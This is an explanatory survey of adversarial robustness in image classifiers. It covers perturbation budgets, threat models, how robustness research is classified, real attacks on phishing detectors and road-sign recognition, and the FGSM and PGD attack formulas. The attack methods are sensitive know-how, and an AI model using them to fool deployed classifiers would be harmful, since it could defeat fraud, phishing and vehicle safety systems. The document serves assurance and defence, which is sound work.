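# Assuring the robustness of neural networks: how work on understanding, detecting and mitigating adversarial examples and on adversarial training is classified

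## Adversarial examples and the measures of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice. A network is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct despite such changes. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and the definitions are easiest to understand in that setting. The problem is older than image networks and also affects spam filters and malware detectors.

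### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and programmers usually divide by 255 to get a range of 0 to 1. A classifier is a function f that takes such a list, x, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

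The function contains many adjustable values, called weights, and training sets them. This requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. To calculate it, the training program usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then calculates how fast the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

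A list of such rates of change is called a gradient, and it can be computed for the input as well as for the weights. With the weights held fixed, the input gradient has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss changes with one pixel value. An entry of 2 means that raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. An attacker can use these entries to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value, and many attacks are refinements of this step.

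### The formal definition and the size of a change

Let y be the correct label of the image x. Let ε, the perturbation budget, be the largest change that the attacker may make. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and the highest-scoring class in f(x′) is not y.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give nearly the same definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They add that papers differ on whether the network must have classified the original x correctly.

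The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns 3,072 separate changes into a single size. The two most common norms in the literature are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of robust networks with fixed budgets, and much of the field now reports its results at those budgets. The main dataset in RobustBench is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. RobustBench also uses ImageNet, whose standard version has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

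For CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of an image at once, each by up to 8 levels out of 255 in either direction, or about 3% of the range. (The ImageNet budget is half that, 4/255.) The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and it limits the combined size of the changes. Within it, an attacker can change every value by a little over 2 levels, about 254 values (one-twelfth of the image) by 8 levels each, or a single value by 127 levels, half the range. Changing every value by 8 levels produces an image at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the original, three and a half times the ℓ2 budget, while changing one value by 127 levels exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Because each budget allows changes that the other rules out, a robustness figure for one norm cannot replace a figure for the other.

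The definition also assumes that y is still the correct label after the change. Croce and colleagues chose budgets at which it should be, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested that assumption. A small group of people and the language model GPT-4 classified 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that a leading network had got wrong under attack. Their average performance was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and the researchers rejected 727 of the attacked images, more than a quarter, as invalid. An attack within a budget meant to preserve the label can therefore still make the label wrong, so a score of 100% is probably not a sensible target.

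### Spam filters, then photographs

The first attacks of this kind were outside image recognition. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, because an email altered too much no longer sells the product. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through and makes them only if the gain exceeds the cost. This cost plays the same role as distance in the later definition. The model assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and worked out how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it.

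In 2013 two groups independently developed attacks that follow the gradient. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They only added keywords, because deleting material from a PDF tends to corrupt it. Five to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a simple linear detector. The attack worked nearly as well when they did not know the detector's parameters and trained a substitute on 100 sample files labelled with the detector's outputs.

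Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same to image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network and image they tried, they found a nearly indistinguishable version of the image that the network misclassified. In their work on handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left 51% correctly classified, while changes about one-sixteenth the size, chosen by optimisation, caused the network to misclassify all of them.

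The second paper made the subject famous, and many later authors date the field from it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered phenomena that security researchers had already explored. The objection has some force, because the 2004 paper already described an opponent who studies each new defence and changes tactics, yet evaluations of image defences often left that opponent out.

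### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can replace the whole image.

An attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one, such as having a malicious program classified as harmless. The attacker's capabilities include the norm and budget that limit the size of a change, but such a limit is not always appropriate. Malware writers can change a program as much as they like provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a poor match for real threats, but defend them on the ground that a network that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Passing the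 small-change test, however, proves little about a network's robustness to stickers on a road sign.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three kinds of attack by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between these, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are more realistic, but Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attackers, citing the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence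 that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with partial knowledge, but the reverse does not hold.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence in place. Vassilev and colleagues include this in their definition of white-box knowledge, which is reasonable, but in practice a tester may have every weight of the network and still run a standard attack with default settings that the new defence happens to block. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on networks that predict how an environment will develop, classes a test with one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence as non-adaptive, and does not accept it as evidence for any claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

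Threat models also limit which results can be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering robots and similar machines, gives the example of one success rate for a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training and another for a printed patch that makes a robot fail at its task. Ranking these two rates is meaningless because they measure different risks.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

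Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst change the budget allows. The example here uses ten test images and two attacks, A and B, both within the budget. The last column shows the true result under the worst allowed change, which nobody sees in practice.

| Image | Unaltered | After attack A | After attack B | Worst allowed change |
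|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 8, 9 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Share right | 90% | 60% | 70% | 40% |

Clean accuracy is 90%. Robust accuracy is estimated at 60% using attack A alone and 70% using attack B alone. The attacker needs only one success per image, so an image should count as lost if either attack breaks it. That leaves images 1 to 5, or 50%. True robust accuracy is 40%, because image 5 has an adversarial example that neither attack found. Image 10 counts as wrong in every measure because the attacker can leave it unchanged. For the same reason, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

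Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, which is the central difficulty in measuring robustness. Any attack gives only an upper bound, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound, though often a very pessimistic one. Biggio and colleagues ran into the problem of weak attacks in 2013, when their basic attack had little success against neural networks, which seemed much more robust than the other detectors. The attack was stopping after a few steps because the gradient was close to zero over large regions. Once they added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones, the attack could continue and got past the neural networks far more often.

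*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, as measured by a standard battery of four attacks. The attacks thus overturn about one in five of its correct answers. The best ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the robust one makes roughly thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel complains that papers on robustness rarely report this last comparison, so a buyer cannot judge how much clean accuracy a robust network gives up.

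### What assurance asks for

A robust accuracy of 75.28% is a test score, but assurance in safety and security engineering requires more. NIST's glossary defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. In the international standard from ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019), someone likewise states a claim about a system and supports it with argument and evidence. Engineers often set this out in a document called a safety case. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a safety case as a justification that a system is safe for a given application in a defined operating environment. It also notes that UK regulation makes safety cases mandatory for nuclear energy. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) extends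 the practice to components that learn from data.

A robustness score can support the claim that nobody can make a car's camera misread a stop sign, but only with further assumptions that someone has to defend: that the perturbation budget covers what a vandal with stickers can do, that no attack is more effective than those tested, and that the test images resemble the road. Running more ordinary tests cannot establish these assumptions. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker can search for it deliberately.

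Robustness is one of the themes in Jin Zhang and Jingyue Li's 2020 systematic review of testing and verification for neural-network-based safety-critical control software. Zhang and Li divide research on robustness into four groups: understanding adversarial examples, detecting them, mitigating their effect, and adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

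## How methods are sorted into the four groups

The four groups come from Zhang and Li's review of the literature on control software for cars, aircraft and other machines whose failure can kill people. They released the review as a preprint in 2019, and a journal published it in 2020 as *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*.

### From 950 papers to 17

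Zhang and Li searched six digital libraries for papers from January 2011 to November 2018, using terms such as "self-driving car", "verification", "safety" and "deep learning". After removing duplicates, they had 950 papers. They narrowed these to 254 by title and keywords, then to 105 by abstract, and then to 27 by introduction and conclusion. They added 56 papers from the reference lists of those 27, for a total of 83. Twenty-five of the 83 were preprints, which they included because the field was young.

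Two-thirds of the papers came from reference lists. The search terms included neither "adversarial" nor "robustness", so most of the robustness papers were probably found that way. The selection reflects what people working on safe control software were citing by 2018, rather than the literature on adversarial examples as a whole.

Zhang and Li sorted the papers using thematic analysis, a qualitative research method in which the analyst labels the relevant content of each paper with short codes, merges the codes into themes, and groups the themes under broader ones. A 2003 survey by Taylor and colleagues had sorted similar work by technique, such as formal methods and run-time monitoring. Zhang and Li sorted by aim instead, because they thought many traditional techniques no longer worked on neural networks. They set aside four papers that offered ideas without a detailed method. Some of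 the remaining 79 papers fitted several themes, but for simplicity Zhang and Li assigned each paper to one, based on its main contribution.

The result was five themes:

- assuring robustness (17 papers)
- improving failure resilience, meaning tolerance of hardware and software faults (11)
- measuring and ensuring the completeness of tests (7)
- assuring safety properties, such as a rule that the system never enters a dangerous state (13)
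- improving interpretability, meaning people's ability to see why a network gives the answers it does (31)

Within the robustness theme, seven papers are about understanding adversarial examples, six about detecting them, two about mitigating their effect and two about adversarial training.

| Group | Paper | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* | Makes unrecognisable images that a network classifies with high confidence |
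| Understanding | Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples* | Traces adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks |
| Understanding | Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), *Is deep learning safe for robot vision?* | Attacks the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot |
| Understanding | Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), *Measuring neural net robustness with constraints* | Measures how frequent and how severe adversarial examples are |
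| Understanding | Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), *Parseval networks* | Designs a network to be robust from the start |
| Understanding | Carlini and Wagner (2017), *Towards evaluating the robustness of neural networks* | Builds stronger attacks, which defeat defensive distillation |
| Understanding | Gu and Rigazio (2014), *Towards deep neural network architectures robust to adversarial examples* | Adds a layer-by-layer penalty during training |
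| Detecting | Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), *A game-based approximate verification of deep neural networks* | Searches for adversarial examples as a two-player game |
| Detecting | Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), *DeepSafe* | Finds regions of inputs that may be safe, then tries to prove it |
| Detecting | Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), *Detecting adversarial samples from artifacts* | Flags inputs using estimates of density and uncertainty |
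| Detecting | Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), *Feature squeezing* | Flags inputs whose prediction shifts when the input is simplified |
| Detecting | Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), *Feature-guided black-box safety testing* | Runs a game-based search without looking inside the network |
| Detecting | Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), *On detecting adversarial perturbations* | Attaches a small detector network to the classifier |
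| Mitigating | Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), *Distillation as a defense to adversarial perturbations* | Trains a second network on the first one's probabilities |
| Mitigating | Papernot and McDaniel (2017), *Extending defensive distillation* | Revises that method to resist three newer attacks |
| Adversarial training | Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), *Improving the robustness of deep neural networks via stability training* | Trains for stable outputs under small changes |
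| Adversarial training | Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), *Understanding adversarial training* | Treats the training as optimisation against the worst nearby input |

### Where the sorting goes wrong

Zhang and Li define robustness as a network's ability to cope with erroneous inputs, whether adversarial or accidental. Yet all four groups are about adversarial examples, and work on accidental errors, such as those caused by fog or a dirty lens, is scattered over other themes. For instance, a tool that generates varied driving scenes comes under test completeness, and a method for spotting a self-driving car's perception failures comes under failure resilience. Zhang and Li partly acknowledge the problem by calling protection against non-adversarial disturbances a research gap.

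The detecting group combines two kinds of method. Feinman, Xu, Metzen and their co-authors built components that run alongside a working network and flag suspicious inputs. The two game-based searches and DeepSafe examine a finished network before anyone relies on it. Neither kind can replace the other for assurance, because a search that finds no adversarial example provides evidence about the network but does not stop attacks, while a detector may stop an attack without making the network itself less fragile.

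The understanding group is even more mixed. Only the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues is mainly an explanation. Three others present attacks, one presents a measure, and the remaining two present defences: Parseval networks and Gu and Rigazio's training penalty. Zhang and Li put these two in the understanding group because they help to show what makes a network robust, but any defence that works does this too. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, list both methods as defences, alongside defensive distillation, which Zhang and Li place under mitigating.

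The rule of one category per paper causes some of the trouble. Besides its explanation, the Goodfellow paper contains a fast attack and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the first version of adversarial training. Because of the rule, it is missing from the adversarial training group. Vassilev and colleagues credit Madry and colleagues with developing the method further in 2017, but that work is not among the 83 papers. The two papers in the group are therefore a poor guide to how much research on adversarial training existed. The catalogue by Serban and colleagues lists 45 defences, nine of them under adversarial training.

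The same rule probably explains why the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that coined the term "adversarial examples" is classified under interpretability, since it also examines what individual neurons represent.

Proofs about adversarial examples are the largest body of misplaced work, and most of them are outside the robustness theme. Reluplex, a program that proves properties of small networks, comes under safety properties because its makers tried it on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Two other papers under safety properties are directly about adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues search exhaustively for misclassifications near an image, and Narodytska and colleagues verify that a simplified type of network resists adversarial changes. DeepSafe uses Reluplex but comes under detecting. A 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues, *Towards proving the adversarial robustness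 of deep neural networks*, is one of four papers that Zhang and Li left unsorted.

### Other ways to divide the field

Zhang and Li's scheme is one of many. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) complain in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* that surveys of different kinds of defence use such different taxonomies that it is hard to get a comprehensive view.

*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) divides defences into reactive and proactive ones. A reactive defence deals with adversarial examples after the network has been built, by detecting them, reconstructing a clean input or verifying the network. A proactive defence makes the network more robust before anyone attacks it, through distillation, adversarial training or a more robust design. Oddly, Reluplex counts as reactive, although an engineer can run it long before the first attack.

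Serban and colleagues also considered the terms "reactive" and "proactive" but dropped them. In their usage, a reactive defender responds to known attacks, while a proactive one tries to anticipate new ones. Small changes within a norm budget are a known threat, so most of the literature is arguably reactive. Adversarial training against such changes is therefore proactive by Yuan and colleagues' definition but reactive by Serban and colleagues'. Buyers can't know what a product's "proactive defence" means unless the seller defines the term.

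Serban and colleagues instead classify defences by where they sit. Guards are placed in front of the network and leave it unchanged. They either detect adversarial inputs or transform every input to weaken an attack. Defences by design alter the network or its training. They consist of adversarial training, architectural defences and certified defences, the last of which use formal verification. The boundary is not perfectly clear, because the guards include an "in-layer" detector.

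How a paper is classified depends heavily on the scheme. Zhang and Li list the paper by Gu and Rigazio under understanding, Serban and colleagues under architecture, and Yuan and colleagues under input reconstruction. The paper contains material for more than one of these labels, including a network trained to turn adversarial examples back into the originals, so the survey writers had to choose one.

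*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) sorts defences into three main classes: detection, robust optimisation and gradient masking. Robust optimisation covers adversarial training, regularisation (extra terms in training that limit how sharply the network reacts to small changes) and certified defences. Gradient masking covers defences that make gradients useless to an attacker. This class is awkward because gradient masking is a side effect that many kinds of defence can have. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack designed to get past defences that depend on it.

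*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) first divides defences by whether they have a mathematical guarantee. Provable defences do, but they often need too much computation to be practical. Empirical defences, which need less computation but have no guarantee, consist of robust training, detection and purification (removing an adversarial change from the input before classification).

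The 2025 NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues has a narrower purpose, which is to identify defences that have held up, since stronger attacks have defeated many published proposals. It lists three classes: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which classifies noisy versions of the input and returns the most likely answer) and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or add computing time. The report does not list detectors. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and later work found that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

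The next table matches four of these schemes to Zhang and Li's groups.

| Zhang and Li's group | Yuan and colleagues | Serban and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | no class | no class | no class | no class |
| Detecting | adversarial detecting (reactive) | detection (guard) | detection (empirical) | no class |
| Mitigating | input reconstruction (reactive); distillation, robust design (proactive) | input transformation (guard); architectural defences (by design) | purification (empirical); randomised smoothing (provable) | randomised smoothing |
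| Adversarial training | adversarial training (proactive) | adversarial training (by design) | robust training (empirical) | adversarial training |
| Mostly outside the robustness theme | network verification (reactive) | certified defences (by design) | formal verification (provable) | formal verification |

The row for understanding is empty because the other schemes sort only defences. Yuan, Serban and their co-authors cover attacks and the causes of adversarial examples, but separately from defences. Adversarial training is the only class that appears in every scheme. The placement of verification varies most between schemes. Mitigating is the least uniform group, as it includes both methods that rebuild the network and methods that leave it unchanged.

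### Four questions for placing a method

Most of these disagreements arise because each scheme starts with a different question. Yuan and colleagues ask first about timing, Serban and colleagues about location, and Fenaux and colleagues about evidence. It is easier to answer these questions separately and then choose a group.

Methods can be sorted by when they act. Wu and colleagues divide a network's life into five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference, when the network is in use. They place defences against adversarial examples at three of these stages: choosing a robust architecture before training, adversarial training during it, and detection and purification at inference. The post-training stage also needs to be covered, because that is when testers attack the finished network or try to prove something about it.

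*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences for pre-trained models, sorts methods by whether they change the input, the model or neither.

In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, the four groups of methods differ in what they output. A detector labels an input as adversarial or benign, purification returns a cleaned input, and adversarial training produces a network. Testing methods produce results such as an adversarial example, a robustness score or a proof about the network.

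The evidence for a method may be an argument, a set of attacks that failed, or a proof. It matters whether the attacks were adaptive, and which norm and perturbation budget the proof covers.

The first three answers determine the group:

- If the method leaves both network and inputs alone and returns knowledge about the network, it belongs to understanding. Attacks, measures and proofs about a finished network all go here.
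- If it returns a verdict on each input while the network is in use, it belongs to detecting.
- If it returns a network trained on adversarial examples, made during training and given their correct labels, it is adversarial training.
- If it changes the network or the input in any other way to reduce the harm, it belongs to mitigating.

The evidence has no bearing on the group. It determines how much weight a safety argument can put on the method.

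Applying these rules to the 17 papers moves Parseval networks and Gu and Rigazio's penalty from understanding to mitigating, and the two game-based searches and DeepSafe from detecting to understanding. Stability training moves from adversarial training to mitigating, because Zheng and colleagues train with random noise instead of adversarial examples. The understanding group grows from 7 papers to 8 and mitigating from 2 to 5, while detecting shrinks from 6 to 3 and adversarial training from 2 to 1. Reluplex would also join the understanding group. This count places each paper in only one group for comparison, but the rules work better on methods than on papers. When methods are sorted separately, the Goodfellow paper appears under understanding for its explanation and its attack, and under adversarial training for its defence.

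Products with several parts also need each part classified separately. Yuan and colleagues describe a defence called MagNet, which first tries to detect adversarial inputs and then reconstructs any inputs that pass the detector. Serban and colleagues list MagNet as a detector. Under the four questions, it is a detector followed by a purifier, and an assessor would want evidence for each part and for the combination.

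Three methods that are harder to sort show why evidence needs a separate question. Diffusion purification cleans each input before classification, using an image generator trained to remove noise. Randomised smoothing also works on each input as it arrives. The third method is a certified detector, which here means one with a proof that no change within the budget can both alter the network's answer and go undetected.

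| Method | When it acts | What it changes | What it outputs | Evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purification | in use | the input | a cleaned input | failed attacks | Mitigating |
| Randomised smoothing | in use | the input, by adding noise | a label, with a guarantee for some inputs | proof, for ℓ2 changes | Mitigating |
| Certified detector | in use | nothing | a verdict on the input | proof | Detecting |

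Diffusion purification and randomised smoothing act at the same stage and on the same thing, but Fenaux and colleagues put them on opposite sides of their main division because only smoothing comes with a guarantee. The two methods can share a component. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers combined a ready-made diffusion model with an ordinary, highly accurate classifier and used smoothing to obtain certified robustness to ℓ2 changes. An assessor who sees "diffusion" in a product description therefore still has to ask whether the system's robustness is proven or supported only by a record of failed attacks. Even where there is a proof, smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs.

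The certified detector is hard to place in any scheme that separates proof from detection. Fenaux and colleagues list detection only among empirical defences. Serban and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Silva and Najafirad all have one class for detection and another for certification or verification, so a certified detector would belong in both. Under the four questions, it is a detector with stronger evidence than most. But the proof covers only missed attacks, and a detector that flags every input would miss none, so an assessor also needs to know how often the certified detector flags unaltered inputs.

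## Choosing a threat, finding adversarial examples and measuring exposure

Testing a network is the practical side of the understanding group. It involves deciding which input changes to consider, how to search through them, and how to express the results as a number. A poor choice in any of these can make a fragile network look safe.

### What attackers do to systems in use

Research attacks typically change every pixel by a tiny amount, but people who attack working systems have mostly used cruder tricks. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check claims for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used various wigs to get fake driving licences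 past the service.

Phishing pages, which imitate the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords, are a better-documented case. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied pages that had left a security company's commercial detector uncertain. Vassilev and colleagues report that the team identified 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 uncertain ones. However, Apruzzese and colleagues' conference slides put the uncertain pages at 9,000 for July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and the team looked closely at only a small subset of the rest, so the 100 pages should not be read as a rate of about 2%.

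None of the 100 pages showed signs of a gradient-based attack. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reproduce the list of tricks: 25 pages had the company's name in a changed style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 used cropping and three used masking. The counts in the full list total 147, so some pages combined several tricks. Two researchers inferred the tricks by looking at the pages, and nobody could confirm that a particular trick got a page past the detector.

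Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients, though they concede this does not prove that attackers never use gradients. They offer an economic explanation, quoting the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who argued that computing an adversarial example is cheap but building a tool that produces many varied attacks is expensive. This evidence is from 2022, and the argument weakens as software becomes cheaper to write.

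Road signs are the usual example of a physical threat. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading US brands. Each attack uses printed patches to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car's camera. The cars' networks are secret, so the team designed the patches against public networks and relied on them also working on the cars. They tried 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign, three times each. Only two combinations ever succeeded, and they did so every time, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when attacks designed against one academic network were used on another.

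The low average is less reassuring than it looks, and results on one car, good or bad, are weak evidence about another. Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the same car, which missed the sign in every run. One of these attacks had carried over in only 18.9% of the original tests. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions.

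Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains part of the gap between cars and academic networks. Three of the four cars remembered a sign they had seen for one second, even after the team hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past. A patch that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, but one that creates a false sign has to work only once. If each kind of patch succeeds in half of the video frames, both have a conventional success rate of 50%, but the car may miss the real sign in 0% of approaches and report the false one in 100%. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had it.

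A tester should begin with a written description of the allowed changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses this as a set S of changes that the attacker may make to an input. For a road sign, S should contain stickers of a stated size, viewed from every distance and angle at which the car might read the sign. For a phishing detector, S should contain blurred and cropped logos, provided that the page still deceives people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested whether evasive pages deceive people in two studies with 470 participants. The participants spotted real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, so an attacker who changes a page to get past the detector can end up deceiving fewer of the people who see it.

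### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to show the arithmetic behind small-norm attacks. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 picture, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. It answers "cat" if the score is above zero, and one picture scores 0.4.

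An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 may change each value by about 0.031. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change takes only about 0.0003 off the score, but there are 3,072 of them. With m for the mean absolute weight and n for the number of inputs, the total shift is

ε × m × n = (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

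The score falls from 0.4 to −0.56, and the answer is no longer "cat".

If the attacker tosses a coin to choose the direction of each change, most of the changes cancel out. The score then typically shifts by ε × m × √n, or about 0.02, and is as likely to rise as to fall. The deliberate attack shifts the score √n times as far, which is 55 times here and 388 times for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A network can therefore withstand random noise and still misclassify a picture after a much fainter deliberate change.

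Testing the same classifier under the wrong norm can give a misleading picture of its robustness. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best attack shifts the score by only 0.5 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.28, and the classifier still answers "cat". Suppose a second classifier gives one input value a weight of 1 and ignores all the others. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, an attack can shift its score by up to 0.03 within the ℓ∞ budget and up to 0.5 within the ℓ2 budget. If both classifiers start from a score of 0.4, the first is robust only under the ℓ2 budget and the second only under the ℓ∞ budget.

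### Three attacks

A neural network has no single fixed weight for each pixel, so an attacker uses the input gradient instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, calculates

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, and ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. To obtain a particular wrong label, the attacker subtracts the gradient calculated for that label, as Yuan and colleagues describe.

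FGSM needs only one gradient calculation per image, so it suits a quick first check and generating adversarial examples during training. For a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the worst allowed change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, and a single long step can overshoot. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports FGSM error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. The error rate changed little across this sixteenfold increase, which suggests that the single step failed to use most of the extra budget.

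Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The step size is α, and Π is a projection, which moves the picture back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. With ε = 8 levels, a pixel value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so the projection resets 109 to 108. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget. PGD is the usual choice for estimating robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

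Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, then attacked it in several ways, always with a budget of 8 levels.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD | 50.0% |
| 30-step PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 46.8% |
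| 20-step PGD | 45.8% |

All of these figures describe the same network. A tester who used only adversarial examples made on an ordinary network would report a robust accuracy of 86.0%, nearly twice the lowest figure. One who stopped PGD after seven steps would report about four percentage points more than the lowest figure. Testers can reduce this overestimate by adding steps and random restarts until the accuracy stops falling. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

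They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better, although they could not rule out rare points with a much higher loss.

Some reported robust accuracies are impossibly high, which shows that the attack used to measure them was too weak. Mądry and colleagues noticed that a paper by Shaham and colleagues, one of the 17 in Zhang and Li's robustness theme, reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same plain grey. The network must then give every picture the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

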